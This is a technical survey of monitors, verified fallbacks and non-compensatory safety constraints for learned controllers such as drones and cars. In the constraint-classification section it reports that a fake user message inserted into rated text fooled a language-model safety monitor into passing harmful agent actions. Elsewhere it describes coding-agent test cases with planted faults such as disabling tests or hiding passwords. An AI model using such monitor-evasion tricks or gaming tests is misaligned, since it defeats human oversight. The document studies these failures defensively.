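# Non-compensatory safety constraints and verified fallback functions for learned controllers

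## What a learned controller and its fallback are

A learned controller gets its behaviour from training, on recorded data or by trial and error, rather than from rules an engineer wrote. Neural networks trained this way fly drones, steer cars and regulate industrial processes. Engineers can rarely prove that such a network will never do anything dangerous, so they often leave it in charge of ordinary operation and add two simpler parts. A monitor detects from measurements when danger is near, and a fallback, a simple and deterministic control function, then takes over or limits what the network may do. The fallback protects non-compensatory safety constraints, meaning that no gain in speed, comfort or output can make up for breaking one.

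### The control loop

Control engineers call the system being controlled the plant, whether it is a car, an aircraft or a chemical reactor. Its state is the list of quantities that, together with future commands, determine what it does next. For a car on a straight road, position and speed are enough. A controller takes the state from sensors and issues a command, such as a braking force or a rudder angle, which an actuator carries out. The sensors then measure the new state and the controller issues its next command. This cycle is called a feedback loop, and in flight control it repeats ten or more times a second.

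Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, write the loop as ẋ = F(x, u), where x is the state, u the command and ẋ the rate at which the state changes. The command must lie in a fixed set U determined by the actuators' limits, such as a brake's maximum force or a rudder's maximum angle. These limits cause much of the difficulty of safe control, because a controller with unlimited force could bring the plant to safety from almost any state.

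A learned controller computes u from x, or from raw camera images, using many numerical weights set by training. Engineers use learned controllers where hand-written rules work badly, such as for recognising a pedestrian in a camera image or manoeuvring in conditions for which nobody has an accurate equation. In reinforcement learning, the controller learns by trial and error, usually in simulation. Training adjusts the weights to raise an expected total score, in which safety is often one term among several. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, describe vehicles, drones and robots that now also use foundation models, very large networks trained on broad data, for perception, reasoning and planning. They call the behaviour of these models stochastic, opaque and data-driven, and each of those properties makes it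 harder to show that the whole machine is safe.

### Why tests and proofs fall short

Industries demand different levels of safety, and civil aviation has the best-known figure. Under *AC 25.1309-1B*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 guidance for large airliners, any catastrophic failure condition must be "extremely improbable". A catastrophic condition is one that would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. "Extremely improbable" means that the FAA does not expect the condition to occur during the operating life of all aircraft of a type, and that its average probability is on the order of one in a billion per flight hour or less.

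The figure of one in a billion comes from the airworthiness rules for Concorde, which allowed a total probability of one in ten million per flight hour for all catastrophic failure conditions. British regulators found it impractical to add up every hazard, so they assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred such conditions and gave each an equal share. One in a billion is therefore the limit for each condition, and the FAA states that it is not a target for the accident rate. The rule also requires that no single failure lead to catastrophe, and a calculated probability of one in a billion counts for little if experience shows that the condition can occur.

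Testing cannot show that a real-time controller meets that figure. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to see one failure in a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. The mean time to failure of such a system is about ten billion hours. The expected wait is about 1.14 million years with one copy on test, 114,000 years with ten copies, and 114 years with ten thousand. Even then, a single failure would be too little evidence for statistical confidence. Repairing faults as they appear and extrapolating the improvement hardly helps. For one experimental program, Butler and Finelli calculated that reaching the twenty-third and last necessary repair would alone take 340,000 years of testing.

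Running a million simulated copies would cut the testing time to about fourteen months, but it would test the controller only against the simulator's version of the world. The one-in-a-billion events that matter are the ones the simulator's builders are most likely to have left out. Retraining the network also produces a new program, for which the earlier test hours are at best indirect evidence.

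The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible for complex systems, and it approves conventional airliner software through development assurance rather than test hours. In this process, the developer identifies every requirement, checks that the requirements are complete and correct, and verifies that the design meets them. A neural network fits this process badly because nobody can trace a given weight back to a requirement.

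The remaining option is mathematical proof. Existing tools can compute a set containing every output a network can produce from a given set of inputs, and some combine this with a model of the plant to bound the states the plant can reach. Zheng and colleagues cite a case in which researchers verified a reinforcement-learning controller for emergency braking in this way, and they report that the methods can handle realistic networks of the size that control and perception tasks often need. Researchers can therefore verify some learned controllers, but the results hold only for the inputs and plant model that the analyst specified. They still cannot verify the largest models, because these are too big and their correct behavior in an open-ended world is too hard to state as a property to prove.

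### The monitor and the fallback

The pattern of an untrusted controller, a monitor and a trusted fallback grew out of the problem of upgrading factories. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) describe a plant whose research department had found a way to raise yield and quality. The line manager refused to install it because the last change to the control code had stopped the whole process, and the technician who wrote the code had left. The usual protection, running identical software on several computers that vote on each output, did not solve the problem. A new version installed on a minority of the computers is outvoted even if it is better, and one installed on a majority makes the system fail if it contains a bug.

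Their solution, the Simplex architecture, no longer requires redundant controllers to agree, only to respect the same constraints. Sha and colleagues divided those constraints into safety specifications, which exclude states that cause damage or injury, and performance specifications, such as response time and tracking error. In the demonstration, a personal computer balanced an inverted pendulum while the audience could rewrite the running control software and insert any bugs they liked. According to the developers, control could get better than the trusted baseline but never worse. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied the same scheme to a deposition process in semiconductor manufacturing. Runtime assurance is now the general name for enforcing safety during operation with a monitor and a fallback, and Simplex is the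 form that switches from an unverified controller to a verified one.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the logic with two programs that sort a list. One is slow but formally verified, and the other is fast but no one has managed to verify it. The system runs the fast program inside a wrapper that lets it rearrange the items but not add, delete or alter them. When the program finishes, a quick check confirms that the list is in order. If the check fails, or a timer runs out first, the slow program sorts the list, so the result is always correct however badly the fast program is written.

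Unlike the result in the sorting example, a steering command often cannot be checked quickly for correctness, and a car cannot be returned to its starting state as a list can. Sha's monitor instead checks what state the command would leave the car or other physical plant in, and allows the command only if the fallback could still control the plant from that state. The Boeing 777 follows the same principle. Its normal flight controller is complex and new to that aircraft, while its secondary controller derives from control laws that had been used on the 747 for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft in states from which the secondary controller could still fly it.

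The fallback can be proved correct because its task is simple. A braking fallback only has to stop the car before it hits something, so an engineer can state the task in terms of distance, speed, guaranteed braking force and delay, and reason about every case. A learned driver has to follow a route, merge, overtake and keep its passengers comfortable, and a full specification of all that may not exist. The fallback's simplicity comes with a loss of performance, since a stopped car doesn't get its passengers to their destination. Some industries go further in keeping the safety function separate and simple. Canadian nuclear regulation, for example, requires complete separation of a plant's safety systems from its control systems, as Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum note in *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity*.

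Hobbs and colleagues point out that a monitor and fallback can be verified without assuming anything about how the main controller works, because the proof covers any command that controller might send. Verification therefore gets no harder as the network grows, and it doesn't have to be repeated after retraining. The main controller can even be a person, such as an F-16 pilot whose aircraft has an automatic system to keep it from flying into the ground or, in an example of Sha's, a patient pressing the button on a morphine pump.

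The fallback covers a failure of the learned controller only under conditions that are easy to overlook. Sha lists three properties to verify besides the control law: faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple component, the simple component runs on time, and it works correctly under all the faults that the designers assumed. For example, a flawless braking law is useless if the network crashes the processor they share. Hobbs and colleagues add that runtime assurance is meant to raise confidence in safety and does not replace the need for some confidence in the main controller.

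### Allowable and recoverable states

The monitor has to act before a constraint is violated. Hobbs and colleagues illustrate this with a car two feet from a wall and moving towards it at 100 miles per hour. The car has not yet violated the constraint that it must not hit the wall, but no controller can prevent the collision. Braking at one g, the acceleration of gravity, the car would need about 100 metres to stop. With the same brakes, it could stop within two feet only if it were moving slower than about eight miles per hour.

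The example separates two sets of states. The allowable set contains every state in which no safety constraint is violated at this moment. If each constraint takes the form φᵢ(x) ≥ 0, the allowable set is the set of x for which all these inequalities hold; for the car, the distance d to the wall must be greater than zero. The recoverable set is smaller. It contains the states from which the fallback, once in control, keeps the plant in the allowable set from then on. With a fallback that brakes at a constant rate a, a car approaching at speed v is recoverable if

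d > v²/2a,

that is, if the distance left exceeds the distance needed to stop. Between the two sets lie the states in which the crash has not happened yet and is certain to.

The recoverable set is invariant under the fallback, meaning that once the plant is inside the set, it never leaves. For example, a car that can stop in time now can still do so a moment later if it has been braking in between. Knowing that the plant is recoverable now therefore guarantees that it will stay recoverable under the fallback, so proving that the fallback is safe essentially means proving invariance.

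Many papers, including that of Hobbs and colleagues, call this set the safe set. "Recoverable" is a better reminder that the set depends on a particular fallback and a particular plant. A fallback that brakes at half the rate needs twice the distance, so its recoverable set on the same road is smaller. The largest such set that any controller could achieve with the same actuators is called the viability kernel. Outside it, better software cannot help. The set also changes if the plant changes. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can alter the dynamics so that the original Simplex design no longer works. For the car, a leaking brake line lowers the braking rate *a*, and a monitor that still uses the old value will classify the car as recoverable when it is not.

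The monitor must therefore hand over control while the plant is still inside the recoverable set, with a margin for delay and measurement error. The line at which it does so is the trigger boundary.

### Verification, validation and certification

People often use "verification", "validation" and "certification" interchangeably, which causes much confusion about what a proof establishes. Hobbs and colleagues define verification as determining whether a system meets its requirements, and validation as determining whether it meets its users' needs. Validating a model means, more narrowly, judging how well it represents reality. Certification determines whether a system conforms to a set of criteria or standards for systems of its class.

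For the car, proving that the fallback always stops short of the wall, given a braking rate a, is verification. Model validation requires measurements to check whether real tyres reach that rate on a wet road. System validation checks whether stopping is what the car's occupants need, for example on a level crossing with a train approaching, which the proof does not cover. A certifying authority will want evidence on all of this, and on how the developer produced it.

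### The order of the work

An engineer who builds such a system starts with the constraints that nothing may offset, because they define the allowable set. The engineer then chooses a safe state that the fallback can reach and hold, such as standstill for a car or a holding circle for an aeroplane, which cannot stop in the air. The engineer also chooses whether the fallback replaces the learned controller's command outright or alters it only as far as safety requires. It is clear what must be proved about the fallback only after these choices are made. The proof yields the recoverable set, which determines where the trigger boundary can lie.

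The reasoning so far assumes that the monitor has the true state and that the fallback still works when the learned controller does not. The engineer has to check the sensing, then look for common-cause failures, which are single events or errors that defeat both controllers at once. The next step is to train and test the complete system. The last is to make the safety case, which is the argument and evidence that the system is acceptably safe in its operating domain, meaning the weather, speeds, places and other conditions for which its builders designed and verified it.

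## Deciding which requirements may not be traded for performance

An engineer planning a delivery drone might list four requirements: it must not hit people, must land before its battery runs out, should be quiet over houses, and should deliver quickly. Some of these belong in the score that training raises, while the others define the allowable set, which the monitor and fallback protect regardless of the score. Even a sound proof about the fallback covers only the constraints in that set, not any requirement the engineer left out of it.

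### Three rules for combining requirements

Researchers who study how people choose distinguish three kinds of rule. An additive rule multiplies each attribute of an option by a weight and sums the results. It is compensatory, because a high value on one attribute can make up for a low value on another. A conjunctive rule sets a minimum for each attribute and rejects any option that misses one. A lexicographic rule compares options on the most important attribute and uses the next most important only to break a tie.

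Conjunctive and lexicographic rules are both non-compensatory, but they lead to different designs. A conjunctive rule only sorts options into acceptable and unacceptable, so performance can decide among the acceptable ones. If no option is acceptable, the rule gives no answer. A lexicographic rule always gives a ranking, but if its first attribute is the probability of a safe flight, it keeps the drone on the ground because any increase in that probability outranks any amount of performance.

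*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025), which sets out axioms for decisions of this kind, notes that a lexicographic order can't be expressed as a single score. Suppose that safety and performance can each take any value from 0 to 1, and that some score respects the order. For each level of safety, the scores for the worst and best performance mark the ends of an interval. Intervals for different levels of safety can't overlap, so each contains a rational number that the others don't. But there are more levels of safety than rational numbers, so no such score exists. Reinforcement learning normally maximises one number, but a lexicographic controller has to track both the probability of staying safe and the expected reward.

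### When a weighted sum lets a violation pass

Suppose the drone's monitor rates each command's risk of hitting a person, running out of charge and leaving the permitted airspace, each on a scale from 0 (absent) to 1 (certain). It weights the ratings 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, adds them up and refuses the command if the total reaches 0.6. A command that is certain to hit a person but carries no other risk scores 0.5, so the monitor allows it. A conjunctive monitor, which refuses any command that violates even one constraint, would refuse it.

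Real software contains rules like this. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) cites a vendor's introductory example that screens messages using weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25. It quarantines messages that score 0.6 or more. A message that is 85% likely to be a request for someone's credentials scores 0.38 and gets through. The same vendor's more detailed guide sets a separate threshold for each hazard.

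A weighted sum can be made to respect every veto, and two papers from 2026 give the exact conditions. Zabolotnii's rule adds up risks and refuses when the total reaches a threshold τ. If each signal is either 0 or 1, and each can occur alone, the rule agrees with the conjunction on every case exactly when

0 < τ ≤ the smallest weight.

At such a threshold, any single violation is enough to refuse a command. If τ is higher than a constraint's weight, a command that violates only that constraint gets through. In the drone example, the threshold would have to be 0.2 or less.

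Besanson (2026), in *One Gate Is Not Enough*, adds up passes instead. Each constraint contributes its full weight if the action satisfies it and nothing if the action fails it, and the system allows the action when the total reaches τ. The highest total that an action can get with one failure is the sum of all the weights minus the weight of the failed constraint. So a vetoed action can get through exactly when

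τ ≤ the total weight − the smallest weight.

For the drone, the threshold on passes would have to be above 0.8. With yes-or-no signals, the two conditions are equivalent except at the threshold itself, because the weights of the passes and violations always add up to the total. Exactly at the threshold, Besanson's rule allows what Zabolotnii's rejects.

A weighted sum can block every action that fails a requirement if its threshold is suitable. With three weights of 1 and a threshold of 2.5, for example, no action with a failure can pass. Lavi (2026), in *The Pre-Action Legitimacy Gap in AI Systems*, overstated the case by arguing that no choice of weights could guarantee this unless the designer turned the score into an explicit set of hard constraints. Besanson made a similar claim in an early draft and withdrew it when a reviewer found the counterexample above. Lavi is still partly right,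 since a sum with such a threshold is effectively a rule that every requirement must be met.

An engineer has little reason to write a conjunction as a weighted sum with a threshold. At the right threshold, the weights no longer affect the decision, and an engineer can easily bring compensation back by accident, for example by adding a fourth constraint with a small weight or by raising the threshold to reduce false alarms. Partial scores also cause problems. Besanson's system gave 0.25 rather than 0 to an action that it should have held for human review, and in some random tests the action passed a threshold that it would have failed with a score of 0. Besanson does not object to using weighted sums to choose among actions that already satisfy every constraint.

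### What a conjunction cannot fix

Zabolotnii compared the rules on a coding agent, a language model that proposes changes to files. Half of the 174 constructed test cases had a planted fault, such as writing outside the permitted folder, hiding a password in encoded text or switching off a program's tests. The other half were harmless counterparts. Of the faulty cases, 63 should have been blocked and 24 sent for human review. With the vendor's weights and threshold, the score rule admitted 56 of the 63 and all 24 review cases. The conjunction admitted none of the 63. It admitted seven of the review cases at first, and none after Zabolotnii improved the detectors on the same test set.

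With a threshold tuned in hindsight, the score rule matched the conjunction on every case, including the two harmless changes that both rules wrongly refused. The conjunction's original advantage came from the vendor's settings, as the condition on the smallest weight predicts.

A model from another company wrote a second, harder test set of 124 cases without access to the detectors or any results, and 79 of the cases contained a fault. The conjunction and the tuned score rule admitted the same 35 of these 79. Zabolotnii examined each of the 35. Two were artefacts of the test setup, 11 involved dummy passwords that the detector ignores by design, and six were of a kind that the detectors were never meant to catch. That left 16 missed faults out of 62, about a quarter, that the detectors should have caught.

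Both papers study software agents on constructed cases, so their error rates can't be used to estimate those of drones or cars. Besanson's simulated purchasing agent used real retail data with artificial defects. The logic still applies to drones and cars, however. A conjunction determines how a monitor combines its warnings, but it cannot supply a warning that no detector gives. If the drone cannot measure its distance from a power line, a strict rule about power lines has no effect. The monitor's designer has to solve the separate problem of sensors that miss a danger they should detect.

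### Penalties in training

In reinforcement learning, the usual way to discourage crashes is to subtract a penalty M from the score for each one. The controller learns to maximise the expected score, so it weights the penalty by the probability of a crash. If a shortcut gains 1 point and raises the crash probability by p, the expected score changes by 1 − pM, which is positive whenever p is below 1/M. With a penalty of 1,000, the controller will take the shortcut if the added crash probability is below one in a thousand. A penalty of a million lowers that limit to one in a million, but the controller will still take the shortcut at any risk below it.

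*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) shows how to check a crash penalty by converting it to kilometres per collision. The designer calculates the crash probability at which driving and staying parked have equal expected reward, then works out the distance driven per crash at that probability. For example, if a ten-kilometre trip earns 1 point, a crash loses 1,000 and staying parked earns nothing, the break-even point is about one crash per thousand trips, or per 10,000 kilometres. The designer can compare this figure with the collision rates of human drivers, which is easier than judging whether a 1,000-point penalty is large enough.

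Some designers openly accept such trades. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) presents a driving reward with added risk terms, which raised success rates and reduced collisions. But in the densest traffic, off-road incidents rose slightly, to 12.8%, which the paper describes as "a necessary trade-off" between keeping a safe distance and finishing the route.

Yet *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that a finite penalty can rule out failure. The plant in the proof is deterministic, so every course of action has a failure probability of either zero or one. Once the plant leaves the viability kernel, the set of states from which some controller can keep it safe, it fails within a maximum time T. The controller can collect only a limited reward in that time, so a large enough penalty makes leaving worse than the worst safe alternative. Above this threshold,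 every optimal controller is safe and collects as much reward as any safe controller could. In theory, raising the penalty further does not reduce performance.

The minimum penalty can be very high because learning algorithms usually discount the future. If a reward t seconds away is multiplied by e^(−t/τ), where τ is the controller's time horizon, then a penalty that arrives T seconds after the fatal mistake is multiplied by e^(−T/τ), and the minimum penalty grows by a factor of e^(T/τ). Massiani and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that loses a point per second until it reaches the far end of a shelf, gains a point per second while falling, and breaks when it lands. If crossing the shelf takes five seconds and the horizon is one second, their formula gives a minimum penalty of about 4.4 for a one-second fall and about 295 for a five-second fall.

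The minimum penalty for failure also depends on the task reward. In a simplified satellite model, any penalty above zero was enough when the satellite earned reward only for resting at its target. When it earned reward for being near the target height at any speed, the minimum rose to 111, because it could earn reward in states where failure was already unavoidable.

The proof also assumes that training finds the exact optimum. A neural network only approximates it, and errors about unsafe states can distort its estimates for safe ones. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether a finite penalty still works despite these errors. For plants with random disturbances, they expect the result to hold if there are states from which the controller can avoid failure under every disturbance. If there are no such states, some risk is unavoidable and the 1/M calculation applies again.

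Many current algorithms reward a controller for varying its choices, which helps it explore. Such a controller gives every command some probability, including fatal ones. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) show in *Viability of Future Actions* that no finite penalty can then reproduce the constraint exactly, although a large enough one comes as close as desired. Once the penalty exceeds a finite threshold, the most probable command in each state is the same as under the true constraint, so an engineer can train with randomness and then deploy only the most probable command.

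Increasing the penalty until the controller stops violating the constraint can also produce a controller that does nothing. *RLVP* (2026) trained controllers on a penalty alone, with no reward for finishing the task. In every run, they learned to avoid violations by not attempting the task and ended with zero success.

### Limits on average violations

Another approach is to limit violations instead of penalising them in the reward. The standard way to do this is a constrained Markov decision process, in which the controller maximises its expected reward while keeping the expected total of a second quantity, such as the number of violations, below a limit. Because an expected total is an average over many trips, a limit of one violation per hundred trips allows one reckless trip if the other 99 have no violations. The controller can also increase its reward by using up the allowance where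 violations raise the reward most.

Massiani and colleagues give an example in which the controller can either stay safe for no reward or fail on purpose for a reward of 1. The discount factor is 0.1, and the limit on discounted risk is 0.01. The failure comes one step later, so failing with probability θ has a discounted risk of 0.1θ. The best controller within the limit therefore fails on purpose 10% of the time.

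A penalty cannot reliably produce even this poor trade-off. The best controller always fails when the penalty is below 10 and never fails when it is above 10. At exactly 10, every probability of failure from 0 to 1 earns the same score, so training could settle on any of them. Only a limit of zero on average violations acts as a non-compensatory constraint, because violations cannot be negative and so no trip can be unsafe if the average is zero.

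Penalties and averages are still useful for training a controller that rarely comes near danger. A separate component, such as a fallback or a safety filter that corrects each command, should enforce the constraint.

### The case for absolute constraints

People disagree about whether any safety requirement should be absolute. Philip Koopman, an engineer, and William Widen, a law professor, argue in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) that reducing total risk is not enough. They propose to call a vehicle acceptably safe only if it meets every one of a set of safety constraints. One would normally limit overall risk, and others would come from law, ethics and the people the vehicle might harm.

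Koopman and Widen discuss a driving system that was recalled because its manufacturer had programmed it to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour. They think the public would still regard the system as an unreasonable risk even if a study found that rolling stops reduced rear-end collisions and made the roads safer overall, because it automates a breach of traffic law. They also imagine vehicles that halve total road deaths while doubling pedestrian deaths, which would shift harm onto people who never chose to ride in the vehicles.

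Their companion paper, *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024), adds the practical objection that nobody can measure the net effect on deaths when the decision to deploy has to be made. American drivers have about one fatality per 74 million miles, and robotaxi companies at the time claimed only one to three million miles each. A favourable total can also mislead. A new car with automatic emergency braking, which most older cars lack, may have a good crash record even though switching on the computer driver makes it worse. Koopman and Widen also point out that the law doesn't excuse a homicide because the person responsible has saved a thousand other lives.

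*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) reaches a similar position by drawing on the work of Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety. Leveson defines a hazard as a system state that, together with worst-case conditions around it, will lead to an accident. For example, a carmaker cannot stop a lorry from pulling out, but it can keep the car from driving too fast to stop within the visible distance. An engineer defines the allowable set by excluding such hazards, and these explicit constraints give an assessor something specific to check. Dobbe objects that reward functions instead combine many dangerous scenarios into one quantity without spelling out any of them or how to guard against them.

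### The case for weighing every risk

Constraints can cause deaths too. If rolling stops prevented more deaths than they caused, banning them would kill people, even though the victims would be hard to identify. The same reasoning supports early deployment. Koopman and Widen cite an argument that self-driving cars should go on the road once they are 10% safer than human drivers, because waiting for something better means accepting deaths that the cars could have prevented. They also quote a researcher's example of a vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer occupants and 100 more pedestrians. The researcher argued that the public may reject such a vehicle, but anyone who does so has to justify the loss of 900 lives.

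British safety law requires employers to reduce risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). To decide what is reasonably practicable, they must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it, according to a court judgment quoted by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. They may omit a measure only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. This test favours safety, but it is contested. In the Baker case, as the magazine SHP reports, Lord Mance called it "an unjustified gloss" on the words of the statute.

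In practice, the British approach combines weighing with a limit. For sites with major accident hazards, HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* divides risks into three regions. In the lowest, following established good practice may be enough. In the middle, the operator has to show that further reduction would not be reasonably practicable. In the highest, the operator must reduce the risk "almost irrespective of cost". The upper limit therefore works nearly as a non-compensatory constraint, with weighing below it. However, HSE treats the transfer of risk differently from Koopman and Widen. Under *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, any risk that a measure shifts to other people counts against the measure's benefit but does not rule the measure out.

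An absolute rule must also specify how it applies under uncertainty. Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, imagine a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot the skier, who may be acting on purpose or may be innocent. If a rule against killing the innocent forbade any action with the slightest chance of doing so, it would forbid driving to work. If it applied only when the victim was certainly innocent, it would almost never apply. The obvious compromise is to forbid an action when the chance of killing an innocent person exceeds some threshold, such as 5%.

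The threshold fails when two skiers each threaten a different group of ten and each has a 4% chance of being innocent. Shooting either one is within the limit, but shooting both carries a 7.8% chance of killing at least one innocent person, which is over it. Engineers face the same problem on a larger scale. If a car may take a one-in-a-million risk at each manoeuvre, the risk over a thousand manoeuvres is about one in a thousand, even though each manoeuvre was within the limit.

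Weighing everything is also difficult under uncertainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* notes that maximising expected value may give implausible weight to tiny probabilities of enormous outcomes. The result then depends on the numbers that are hardest to estimate.

### Setting the limit once

One reply to these objections is that the designer weighs safety against performance once, when setting the limit, and the controller may not trade that limit away in operation. The drone's minimum distance from people might be three metres because ten would make deliveries impossible and one would leave no room for a gust of wind. The constraint is non-compensatory only in the sense that the drone may never come closer than three metres to someone because a parcel is late.

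Setting a safety limit in advance still means deciding how much risk to accept, but it gives engineers the fixed boundary they need. They could not prove anything definite about the fallback if the boundary of the allowable set moved with the value of each delivery. A fixed limit also prevents the controller from accepting more risk for more reward. A controller that can make that trade will favor situations where the trade looks best, and in many of those it will have underestimated the risk. People who set the limit in advance can take time over it, consult those who might get hurt, and answer for the result.

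Because of the two-skier problem, the limit must cover the whole exposure rather than each decision separately. Civil aviation already does this, since its limit of one in a billion per flight hour is one share of an accepted total risk. An engineer can likewise set a risk budget for the fleet's lifetime and divide it among trips and hazards.

A fixed limit has two further weaknesses. The first is that it does not reward a controller for being safer than the limit requires, so a controller that gains anything by flying closer will stay at exactly three metres. The ALARP duty addresses this by requiring further reductions in risk wherever they are reasonably practicable, and a term in the training score can do the same for the drone. The second weakness is that the designer will not have foreseen everything. For example, a car may have to break an ordinary rule of the road to let a fire engine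 pass. If the learned controller could decide when to make an exception, the constraint would become a preference again, so the designer has to write the exceptions into the constraint and verify them with it.

The reply therefore works for hazards that the designer can describe beforehand. Neither the reply nor any proof about the fallback will show whether three metres was the right distance.

### Classifying the requirements

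The engineer can begin by listing the losses that matter, who would suffer them, and the system states that could lead to them. The engineer can then ask whether any gain in performance could justify breaking each requirement on a single trip. Noise belongs in the score if an urgent enough delivery would justify some extra noise, while keeping clear of people is a constraint if no delivery would justify flying into a person. Extreme examples such as those of Koopman and Widen are useful because they show whether people object to the total harm or to the way it comes about.

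The next check is whether the monitor and fallback can enforce the constraint. Dobbe gives four conditions for any controller that has to maintain safety: it must have the goal and its constraints, be able to affect the system, be able to observe the system's state, and have a model of how the system behaves. If the monitor and fallback don't meet all four for a constraint, the constraint may still be absolute, but someone has to enforce it by other means, such as keeping the drone out of certain places. For example, the fallback cannot prevent one district from suffering most of a fleet's accidents, because no single drone's state shows whether that is happening.

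| Requirement for the drone | Treatment | How the engineer writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep clear of people | Constraint for the fallback | Minimum distance from the nearest person |
| Land before the battery is empty | Constraint for the fallback | Charge at least equal to what the flight to a landing site needs |
| Stay in permitted airspace | Constraint for the fallback | Position inside a fixed boundary |
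| Spread accident risk fairly | Constraint for the operator | Limit on the accident pattern across the fleet |
| Be quiet over houses | Part of the score, unless a law sets a limit | Weight on noise |
| Deliver quickly | Part of the score | Weight on time |

The measurement used to enforce a constraint should not depend on anything the learned controller can influence. Zabolotnii cites a system in which a language model rated the danger of an AI agent's actions out of ten, and any rating of three or more paused the agent until a person decided what to do. Testers added a fake user message to the text being rated. The average rating of a harmful action fell from 8.1 to 3.7, and in 12 of 30 runs the rating fell below the unchanged limit of three.

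Finally, the engineer records each limit with its unit of exposure, the reasons for the number and the name of whoever approved it. Lavi adds that the designer should define in advance what happens when an action fails a constraint, so that refusing it is a planned outcome and not an error. A software agent can ask for more information or wait for a person, but a drone in the air has to do something immediately, so it needs a fallback.

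### When constraints conflict

Sometimes a drone cannot reach any state that satisfies all its constraints. For example, a drone that runs low on charge over a crowded square cannot both land immediately and keep clear of people.

The engineer should look for such conflicts before training. *The Weakest Link* (2026), a paper on training language models under worst-case limits, points out that if no controller can satisfy a constraint, every controller receives an unlimited penalty, and the constraint is at fault. The paper checks for this by finding at least one controller that satisfies the constraint. If the system has a fallback, it can serve as that controller, at least within its recoverable set. If that set is empty or leaves out ordinary flying conditions, the engineer has to change the constraints, the fallback or the drone.

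It is usually best to act early enough to prevent a conflict between constraints. If the drone may enter the airspace over the square only with enough charge to cross it and reach a landing site, the constraints protecting the crowd and the battery never conflict in normal operation. This shrinks the operating domain and rules out some deliveries, but it keeps both constraints absolute.

Some conflicts will remain, because a motor can fail anywhere. For these the engineer needs a lexicographic order of precedence: keep clear of people first, then stay inside the airspace, then save the drone. Such a rule is less extreme here than in everyday operation, because it applies only when no action satisfies all the constraints. Koopman and Widen suggest a simple version for vehicles. Once the software predicts that the vehicle is likely to harm someone, it may brake or steer to reduce the harm,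 but it may not endanger anyone who was not already at risk. A car about to hit a tree could not swerve into a pedestrian, even to save several passengers. They concede that this rule is probably not optimal in a utilitarian sense, but argue that nobody agrees on what would be, and that their rule is easy to state and build.

Corrections can conflict even when the constraints they enforce are compatible. In Besanson's purchasing system, one control replaced faulty prices and another cut orders to fit the budget. Applying them in the opposite order gave a different result at 86 of 243 test points, because the system sometimes checked the budget against the faulty price and never checked it again. Vehicles have a similar physical problem, since hard braking uses up tyre grip that a steering correction may need. The engineer therefore has to set the order of the corrections and check the final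 command against every constraint, including those that an earlier version of the command passed.

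## Choosing the safe state the fallback must reach

Constraints rule out dangerous states, but a fallback also needs a safe state that it can reach and hold. For a car, the obvious choice is standstill, but since 2023 several driverless fleets have had problems because their cars stopped in the wrong place or moved again after stopping.

### From a hazard to a state the fallback can hold

A computer can enforce a constraint only if the engineer writes it in quantities that the sensors measure. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of two aircraft flying in formation at the same height. The loss to prevent is a collision, and the hazard is that the aircraft get too close. If the leader is at (x₁, y₁) and the wingman at (x₂, y₂), a minimum distance of 30 metres becomes

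√((x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)²) − 30 ≥ 0.

The formula contains only positions, but the fallback also needs velocities. If the wingman is closing at 20 metres per second and can slow down at 2 metres per second squared, it needs 100 metres to stop closing and must start slowing at least 130 metres away.

The definition of the recoverable set covers all future time, but a simulation can cover only a finite period. A safe state makes the check finite, because a starting point is recoverable if the fallback can reach the safe state without breaking a constraint on the way and then stay there. The engineer has to check only a manoeuvre of limited length and whether the system can remain in the state it reaches. For a car, that means checking the braking distance and whether the brakes will keep the car still afterwards.

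A fixed-wing aircraft has no standstill, because below a minimum speed its wings no longer hold it up. It can fly in a circle instead. At speed v and bank angle φ the radius is

r = v² / (g tan φ),

where g is the acceleration of gravity. At 60 metres per second and a bank of 30 degrees, the radius is about 640 metres and a lap takes 67 seconds. In a steady wind of 10 metres per second, an aircraft that merely holds its bank drifts about 670 metres downwind on every lap. To keep the circle clear of a hill, the fallback also has to measure its position and correct the bank.

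### Systems that can stop and systems that must go on working

Engineers call a system fail-safe if it can respond to a fault by stopping, and fail-operational if it has to keep working. Roughly speaking, a car is fail-safe and an aeroplane is fail-operational. Control rods can end a nuclear reactor's chain reaction within seconds, but its cooling has to keep working because radioactive decay continues to heat the fuel. This heat is about 6% of full power at first and about 0.4% a day later, which is still 12 megawatts for a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat. At Fukushima in 2011, the operating reactors shut down as designed after the earthquake, but the fuel melted because the tsunami knocked out the power for cooling.

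| System | Safe state | What must still work | What can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Standstill | Brakes or a parking lock | Other traffic, fire, rising water |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | Holding circle | Engine, control surfaces, sensing of attitude and position | Lack of fuel |
| Spacecraft near a station | Orbit that misses the station with thrusters off | Electrical power, temperature control | Slow drift, for example from air drag |
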